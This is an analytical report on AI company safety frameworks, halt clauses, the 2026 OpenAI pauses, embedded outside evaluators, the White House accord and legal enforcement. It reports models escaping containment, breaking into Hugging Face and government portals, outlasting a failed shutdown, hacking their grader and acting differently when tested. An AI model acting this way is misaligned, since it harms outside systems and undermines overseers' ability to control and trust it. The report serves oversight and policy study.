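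Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would define when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. In the most extreme case, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, welcomed the promise to halt.

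Each signatory would define almost everything else for itself, including which risks were severe, how to test for them and what safeguards would be enough. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the companies would work with governments to define the thresholds, but Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024) described only a duty to take input from trusted parties, including home governments "as appropriate".

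The promise to halt also applies only if safeguards *cannot* keep the risk below the threshold, so a company whose safeguards are not ready can keep training by arguing that they will be ready when it releases the model.

Shortly before the French summit, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which it had first published in December 2023 and called "a living document". OpenAI replaced that version two months after the report. A signatory can therefore change its threshold without withdrawing from the Seoul commitments.

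### What each framework requires

The table shows what four signatories promised to do if AI became able to automate AI research or escape human control. OpenAI still used the April 2025 version of its framework to rate a model in September 2026. The other three rows describe frameworks from 2025, and later versions may differ.

| Company and framework | Highest level for AI research or loss of control | What the company must do | Who decides | Exceptions |
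|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | "Critical": AI works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal group; a board committee oversees them | Can adjust safeguards if a rival has a dangerous system without comparable ones |
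| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Review the safety case before release or large-scale internal use | Google's internal governance bodies | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | None; its "critical" level covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | Stop development at the critical level | Meta's senior leaders | Applies only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe |
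| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | AI lies in at least half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure | Not deploy the model | xAI | No explicit one for rivals |

OpenAI and Meta made the most drastic promise, which was to stop development. Meta's promise did not cover automated research, so a Meta model that could build its own successors would not have triggered it. Google promised a review, which could end in approval. The review may still be useful because it applies before staff use the model on a large scale, when an AI that can do research might already be dangerous.

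xAI's threshold is the easiest to check and probably the least informative. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. A model that planned to escape its developers' control might also score well by being honest on the test.

OpenAI's level for automated research is much higher than Anthropic's, because it measures speed by a fivefold acceleration rather than a doubling. The pace METR estimated for Anthropic would be far below that. The two companies use different baselines, and OpenAI could also reach its level by building a superhuman research scientist before progress sped up that much. But if both companies kept accelerating at the same rate, Anthropic would probably have to declare first that it had reached its level.

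OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also had a "High" level below Critical, and barred the release of a High model until OpenAI had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At Critical, OpenAI had to minimize the risks sufficiently during development, even if it never planned to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

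*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, found its structure more sensible than the old one's and welcomed its attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. This is a serious weakness in a halt clause, because OpenAI will seldom have to stop if it can decide that 80% confidence is enough when a model is behind schedule.

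In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents can define catastrophic risk differently, according to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so a danger that counts under one may not count under the other.

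### The exception for careless rivals

News coverage of the April 2025 version focused on a new exception. The headline *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) is accurate but leaves out the conditions. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company undertook to do four things if it used the exception:

- rigorously confirm that a rival's system had really changed the risk;
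- publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its safeguards;
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its standards and could ask which rival it was responding to. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak when the rival has hardly any safeguards.

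The limit on overall risk can let risk build up when several companies apply it in turn. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 1% to 10%. OpenAI could reasonably judge that its better protected model would add only half a percentage point. If OpenAI and four other companies each released a model on this reasoning, the chance would reach 12.5%, even though none of the five had meaningfully increased it.

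There is still a good case for the exception when anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, because withholding one with safeguards does little for safety and deprives defenders of a useful tool. The case is much weaker for AI that could escape its developers' control, because a second such system adds risk regardless of what the first one does.

Other companies had broader exceptions. Google wrote that some of its protections do little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did, so it would not first have to confirm that a particular rival had built something dangerous. Meta had no clause about rivals, but its test of whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe could have a similar effect, because a model is less likely to meet that test if a competitor already offers one that is just as capable. Anthropic had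 a footnote much like OpenAI's until February 2026, when it made its promises to delay depend on its rivals' conduct.

OpenAI does not appear to have used its exception in 2026. It announced stricter safeguards when one of its models reached the Critical level that summer.

### The pause announced on August 18

Two events led to the first pause. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were taking an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, which nobody had told them to attack.

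On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on well-defended systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI added that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's response had several parts, which press reports often combined into one pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) distinguishes them:

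- Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.
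- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to test its safeguards and the models' behaviour.
- It required the strictest security for work on Astra, and many Astra jobs stayed paused until they met the new standard.

The written rule applied most clearly to Astra. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). No threshold required OpenAI to stop after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, so the models involved in the attack had not received that rating.

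OpenAI said it paused for two weeks because of the events and because its internal research was progressing rapidly, and that it wanted to take the time to meet its own standards. The pause covered its latest models intended for release, so it was probably broader than the framework required. It ended after OpenAI had strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI judged for itself when it had done enough, and already described the pause in the past tense when it told the public.

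The changes required a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much as the work it monitored, though this varied a great deal. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

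It is harder to tell whether OpenAI fully kept its promise about Astra. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. In August OpenAI was still writing those safeguard requirements, but it continued some Astra training and testing under them. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated the model Critical and that the work it allowed already met the new standard. That defence is reasonable, but it also means that OpenAI wrote the standard and decided that its own work met it within a few weeks, while the model was waiting.

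On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, the highest danger level in the framework, and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same month. Reaching that level slowed the model's development but did not keep it off the market for long. This is consistent with the framework, which allows OpenAI to release a dangerous model once it considers the safeguards good enough.

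### The pause from September 20 to October 1

A model caused the second pause by getting out of a restricted training environment on September 20. It found a gap in the network controls and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

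OpenAI had a written rule for stopping an individual run, which it had described in August. A likely breach of a critical security boundary would alert several teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the September alert was of this kind, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours.

The pause that followed was much broader than this rule required. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It does not seem to have based the decision on any capability threshold. No law required the pause, and that week President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

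OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked the decision to these reports, but OpenAI's incident report linked it to the escape five days earlier. The timing suggests that the government incidents may have affected when OpenAI announced the pause more than why it paused.

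OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again as AI developed. TechSpot reported more specifically that OpenAI would first confirm that its fixes worked and complete more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the controls. OpenAI would not resume training the model that escaped, and planned instead to start a new run with better alignment training.

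The pause ended on October 1, but OpenAI did not announce this until October 23, so for about three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in effect. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the original escape to a configuration error.

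### "Managing frontier AI risk"

During the September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for a new kind of internal rule. The paper argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, which aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI called safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

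A capability threshold lets OpenAI continue unless tests suggest that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requirement makes it stop unless it can argue that the next step is safe. This requirement would have been useful before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI underestimated a model and therefore did not monitor it. But people who want to continue can also underestimate a model when they write a safety case, so the reviewer has to be willing to reject it.

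OpenAI set out a fuller system on November 18 in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document divides a model's life into three stages, and a model needs a review before it moves from one to the next:

1. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment without live internet access.
2. During internal deployment, when staff can use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely.
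3. During external deployment, OpenAI adds protections against customers who misuse the model and against misaligned behaviour on a large scale.

The review before internal deployment helps fill a gap in the attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI, which mention halting releases but not internal use.

OpenAI also built a faster way to stop research. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system halts the work automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A stop order can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds. If the stop order had worked on September 20, and someone had given it when they acknowledged the alert, the model would have stopped less than 19 minutes after there was first something to detect, instead of nearly three hours after.

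The ability to stop models quickly is real progress, because a company without it cannot reliably keep a promise to stop them. But the 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. Deciding whether to give that order when the model is valuable and the evidence is ambiguous is harder, and faster shutdown does not make the decision easier.

### Stopping after an incident and stopping at a threshold

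The Seoul signatories promised to stop at thresholds they had defined in advance. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra is the clearest example of such a promise affecting a company's work. OpenAI had named the capability in its framework, tested for it, and restricted the model before anyone reported that Astra had caused harm.

In September, by contrast, OpenAI paused after a model did something alarming, and decided only afterwards what it would take to resume. One advantage of responding to incidents is that an escape is much harder to explain away than an ambiguous test score. Another is that a company can respond to a danger that nobody thought to include in its framework. OpenAI's pause also seems to have been broader than its existing rules required, which is evidence that a company will sometimes do more than it promised.

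The disadvantage is that the incident has to happen first. OpenAI was fortunate that its escaped model was only seeking help with a research question. A more capable model might have copied itself or done serious damage in the two and a half hours before someone stopped it.

Stopping after incidents also depends on a company noticing them and being willing to disclose them. TechSpot reported that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. If every disclosed escape leads to an expensive pause, a company has a reason to look less hard for escapes or to describe them as minor. Thresholds give companies a similar reason to run easier tests, but outsiders can at least ask for the results on a known date.

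OpenAI's 2025 framework had Critical levels for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI self-improvement. It had no level at which OpenAI had to stop because a model could undermine safeguards, the danger that most interrupted its work in 2026. The framework listed that ability as a subject for research. A model could therefore escape from its test environment without triggering a halt clause, unless OpenAI thought it was exceptionally good at hacking.

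A company could fix this by having certain incidents trigger a halt. It might promise that if any model gains unauthorized access to an outside system, the company will stop training models of that capability until an outside reviewer confirms the cause and the repair. That promise would not depend on forecasting what the next model can do. In August OpenAI promised to revise its framework to cover safeguards throughout training, and such a rule would fit naturally in that revision.

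## The 2026 pledges to slow down and admit outside evaluators

OpenAI decided on its own when to end its 2026 pauses. In September, Amodei proposed that every leading company slow down and let outsiders work inside it to check that it was taking enough care. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both made agreements with outside evaluators, six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump, and Anthropic had postponed training its next model.

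### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Amodei wrote that the agents had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". They sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

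He also thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when some people were already asking for one. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believed an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

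On this argument, a slowdown helps only if companies use the time well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, was not convinced that they were. He told Fortune (2026) in early September that the companies' temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing". He wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions.

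Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
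- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators unilaterally, but it could not carry out the rest of the plan alone. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because of antitrust law.

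The pledge on evaluators had no trigger and took effect at once, so outsiders could tell within weeks whether Anthropic was keeping its word.

The commitment to slow down was much vaguer. Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" and outside evaluators confirm this, but that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is developed. A company could satisfy Amodei's definition without delaying any capability if its evaluators agreed that it had already taken enough time.

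Altman responded on September 12 by pledging that OpenAI would also embed evaluators with employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The pledge did not limit how fast OpenAI could develop its models.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and executives from six companies signed the accord on September 29, while OpenAI's second pause was still in effect. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI in general, not AI far beyond human ability. Trump had adopted it as his term for all AI, and ordered federal agencies that day to use it.

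The text takes up a single page. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
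3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer addresses a real weakness in how companies handle safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A warning is harder to ignore if it also goes to directors who are independent of those executives. But OpenAI already had a board safety committee, so the accord may have asked more of companies without one.

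Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes any danger level at which a signatory would have to stop training or withhold a model. The closest requirement is the duty to fix problems. A board committee could decide that fixing a problem required halting, but it could also accept a patch, and nobody outside the company could overrule it. The accord does not seem to slow anyone down either. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

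Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A company that ignored the accord would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger. The risk of angering him matters to companies that depend on the government, but it lasts only as long as he cares about the accord, and Trump had told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

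The signatories' allies and critics disagreed about how much was left to do. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a declaration that the job was done. Altman said that day that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", a condition that only OpenAI can judge.

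### What the evaluators can see and publish

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might act against its developer while only staff are using it, or try to corrupt its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model, which testers cannot learn from the model itself. Some models also detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

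Anthropic began to carry out its pledge on October 15 by giving six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and that it wanted to close the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own.

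*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. But EconoTimes reported that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR can therefore tell the public that something is wrong, but perhaps not how it knows. Its November study of Anthropic's pace of progress roughly fit this pattern, with its conclusion intact but most of the best evidence missing.

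OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, and their terms are narrower. OpenAI gives them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, and will publish two reports.
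- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers.
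- Transluce, a research organization, is the fourth.

Apollo's terms are the best documented. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. The terms are stricter about publishing what staff say in conversation. If an engineer told Apollo's team that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

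These terms are respectable for an audit with a defined subject, but they are some way short of employee-level access, because an employee can come across a problem that nobody thought to investigate. Mowshowitz was pleased with the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but he still concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as a way of honouring the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge, which he took as a sign that the company was backing away from it.

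If he is right, the accord made it easier for OpenAI to drop Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access, because the accord calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI could therefore do less than its chief executive had promised and still truthfully say it was keeping a commitment. The programme is a first phase, though, and OpenAI could still widen it.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority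 it gives METR.

METR's public criticism of Anthropic's February risk report is a fairly good answer to the charge that METR is too friendly to AI companies, but companies can still revoke an evaluator's access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. An evaluator that can lose access at any time has a reason to save its harshest criticism for the most serious problems.

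Goodfire's position is more awkward than METR's. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. Mowshowitz thought its role at OpenAI looked a lot like contract work, which may be useful for safety but is not much of a check on the company.

None of these arrangements is known to let an evaluator stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions. Access and resources have improved since then. Nobody outside the companies knows yet what either will do when an evaluator objects to a training run the company wants to start.

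### Anthropic's measures of November 30

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed basing frontier AI laws on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. He also wanted the government to be able to block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

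He announced that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. The table lists the measures that most directly restrict its models, and a promise to stop from the same essay.

| Measure | End date | Test or condition | Outside judge named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks | January, or later | A "higher standard of alignment and security" | No |
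| Hold back general release of new frontier models | None | Better filters against misuse | No |
| Wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days after each model; none for the policy itself | None needed | No |
| Stop | None | Anthropic ceases to believe that it is possible to build AI safely | No |

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic had planned to start it in November. It waited mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic's safety policy does not appear to have required it, so the company probably did more than it had promised.

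The passage does not explain how Anthropic will measure the higher standard. If Anthropic starts training in January, outsiders will know that six weeks have passed but not whether the security is good enough. In September, Amodei had described pacing as something that outside evaluators confirm. METR's staff were already on site by November, and this delay would have set a much better precedent if Anthropic had asked them to confirm that it had met the standard.

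The hold on general release depends on Anthropic's filters, which Anthropic itself judges. It is meant to keep customers from using a powerful model for attacks, a different danger from the one the delay covers. It does not stop Anthropic's own staff from using the model, and the risks of automated research arise from that internal use.

During the 14-day wait, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model to make the next one more capable, which gives it time to find problems before they can spread to a successor. This is the easiest of the measures to check, at least for an evaluator who can see the company's internal records, because it involves comparing dates. But Anthropic adopted the wait as an experiment and can presumably end it at any time. It is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended as a starting point for the law.

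### The promise to stop

The last row of the table comes from a single parenthetical remark by Amodei. He wrote that he considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Taken literally, this is broader than any halt clause Anthropic has in force. It applies whatever rivals do, whereas Anthropic's safety policy promises a delay only when its competitors are either far behind or careful. It also covers everything Anthropic does, not just one model.

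However, the condition is very hard to meet. The promise would not apply if Anthropic believed that its next model was dangerous and its safeguards were inadequate, but still believed that somebody could build AI safely with more time. The condition depends on the beliefs of an unspecified "we", so no test result could show outsiders that it had been met. Whoever "we" refers to would also have to give up a belief on which they had founded a company, and which Amodei used in the same essay to justify continuing.

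Amodei's other reasons for not stopping would still apply if he changed his mind about safety. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a company that no longer believed AI could be made safe might still prefer to build it before China did. The sentence is useful for understanding what Anthropic's leaders think would justify stopping, but it gives the public almost no assurance that the company would stop.

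### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would have used up about half of it.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% of the six weeks, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

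The project uses a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development, and compares when milestones arrive with and without a given restriction. The milestones include an AI that fully automates AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The results vary widely, so the project reports the median.

The delay has so little effect mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Six weeks of research would make them about 13% more efficient, so a training run that would have taken 100 days if started in November would take about 88 if started in January. Anthropic would have recovered 12 of the 42 days. Its researchers could also use the idle computing power for experiments and keep improving existing models during the delay.

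The same model gives much larger effects for a waiting period, because the wait applies again to every new model:

| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic has not promised. The project generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

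These estimates depend heavily on the model behind them, so the exact figures deserve little confidence, but the ranking makes sense. Repeatedly giving up the help of its newest model slows a company's research, while postponing one training run mostly changes the order of its work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That measure got less attention, but by the same logic it may be the most effective.

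Counting only the days of delay also misses some of the benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if it is barely delayed. Lifland gave Anthropic credit for another benefit, that the 14-day wait lets it practise a technique it may need to use for much longer.

### Objections to the pledges

Many people distrust a plan for slowing AI that comes from one of the leading companies, because if every company slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei came close to saying this when he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Gyges went further, and thought the proposal to rely on METR was so inadequate that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

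A related charge is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Amodei acknowledged in September that his advocacy had led to this accusation.

Amodei's November proposals are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of it. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company mainly trying to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with him about both in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he criticised much else. Rules can still favour a large company whose leaders sincerely believe in them, so the details of any law would matter more than Amodei's motives.

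Self-regulation also has defenders. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the voluntary approach agreed between the White House and the companies a positive step in many ways. Companies can adopt an audit within weeks, while a law may take years. Amodei makes a similar case for what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Altman's quick pledge on evaluators fits this account, but OpenAI's narrower programme shows how much of a practice can be lost when a rival copies it.

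Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how safe the best practices are, and he considered even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

The objection about China is that any American slowdown helps a less careful competitor. Amodei's answer is to keep restricting exports of advanced chips, so that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down for safety. But he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. A slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead unless export controls extended it or China also slowed down.

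Lifland saw the same problem and drew a more drastic conclusion. He thought making the risk very small would take many years and probably require a deal with China. He therefore wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations failed. His plan depends on China responding to a pause that would shrink the US lead, and Amodei considers a pause infeasible.

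The American government has shown limited interest in such a deal. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although his summit with Xi Jinping had made some progress. Amodei welcomed one result of the summit, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help contain an accident but would not slow either country down.

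## Who could enforce the promises, and how earlier ones were kept

An outside evaluator can report that a company has broken a promise but cannot make the company keep it. A court or regulator could if somebody had a good legal case, but for most promises about transformative AI, nobody does. Companies made these promises to the public, and the law mainly protects people who signed a contract, gave to a charity, or bought a product or shares. New laws in California, New York and the European Union come closer to making the promises enforceable because they can penalize a company for ignoring its own safety framework, although the two American laws let the company rewrite the framework first.

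### Who may sue under older laws

Five older bodies of American law could apply to a broken promise.

| Legal route | Who may sue | For what | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party, or someone the parties intended to benefit | Breach of an agreed term | Damages, or occasionally an order to perform |
| Charity | The state attorney general, and a few people with a special interest, such as directors | Misuse of charitable assets | Return of assets, orders to the directors or their removal |
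| Public benefit corporation (Delaware) | Stockholders with enough shares | Failure to balance profit against the public purpose | Usually a court order |
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in some states, customers who lost money | A misleading claim that mattered to customers | An order to stop, and sometimes refunds or penalties |
| Securities | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors who bought shares | A false statement about something important to investors | Damages for investors, or penalties |

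People who read a promise on a company's website have no contract with the company, because they gave nothing in exchange. An employee might have a stronger claim, because American courts sometimes enforce a promise when someone reasonably relied on it. For example, an engineer might have turned down a higher salary elsewhere because Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. But Anthropic had reserved the right to amend its policy, and a court would be more likely to award the engineer some lost pay than to order Anthropic to stop training.

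Contract law works much better for a promise with a named recipient. If a company signed the Windfall Clause and failed to pay, the recipient could sue for the whole amount. But the parties to a contract can agree to cancel it, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with their AGI clause.

Charity law matters mainly at OpenAI, whose Foundation is a charity. An attorney general can sue over misused charitable assets without having lost anything personally, and the terms that California and Delaware agreed with OpenAI in 2025 give their attorneys general specific duties to enforce. Members of the public usually cannot sue, even though the charity exists to benefit them, so they can do little except complain if the attorney general prefers to negotiate or has more urgent cases.

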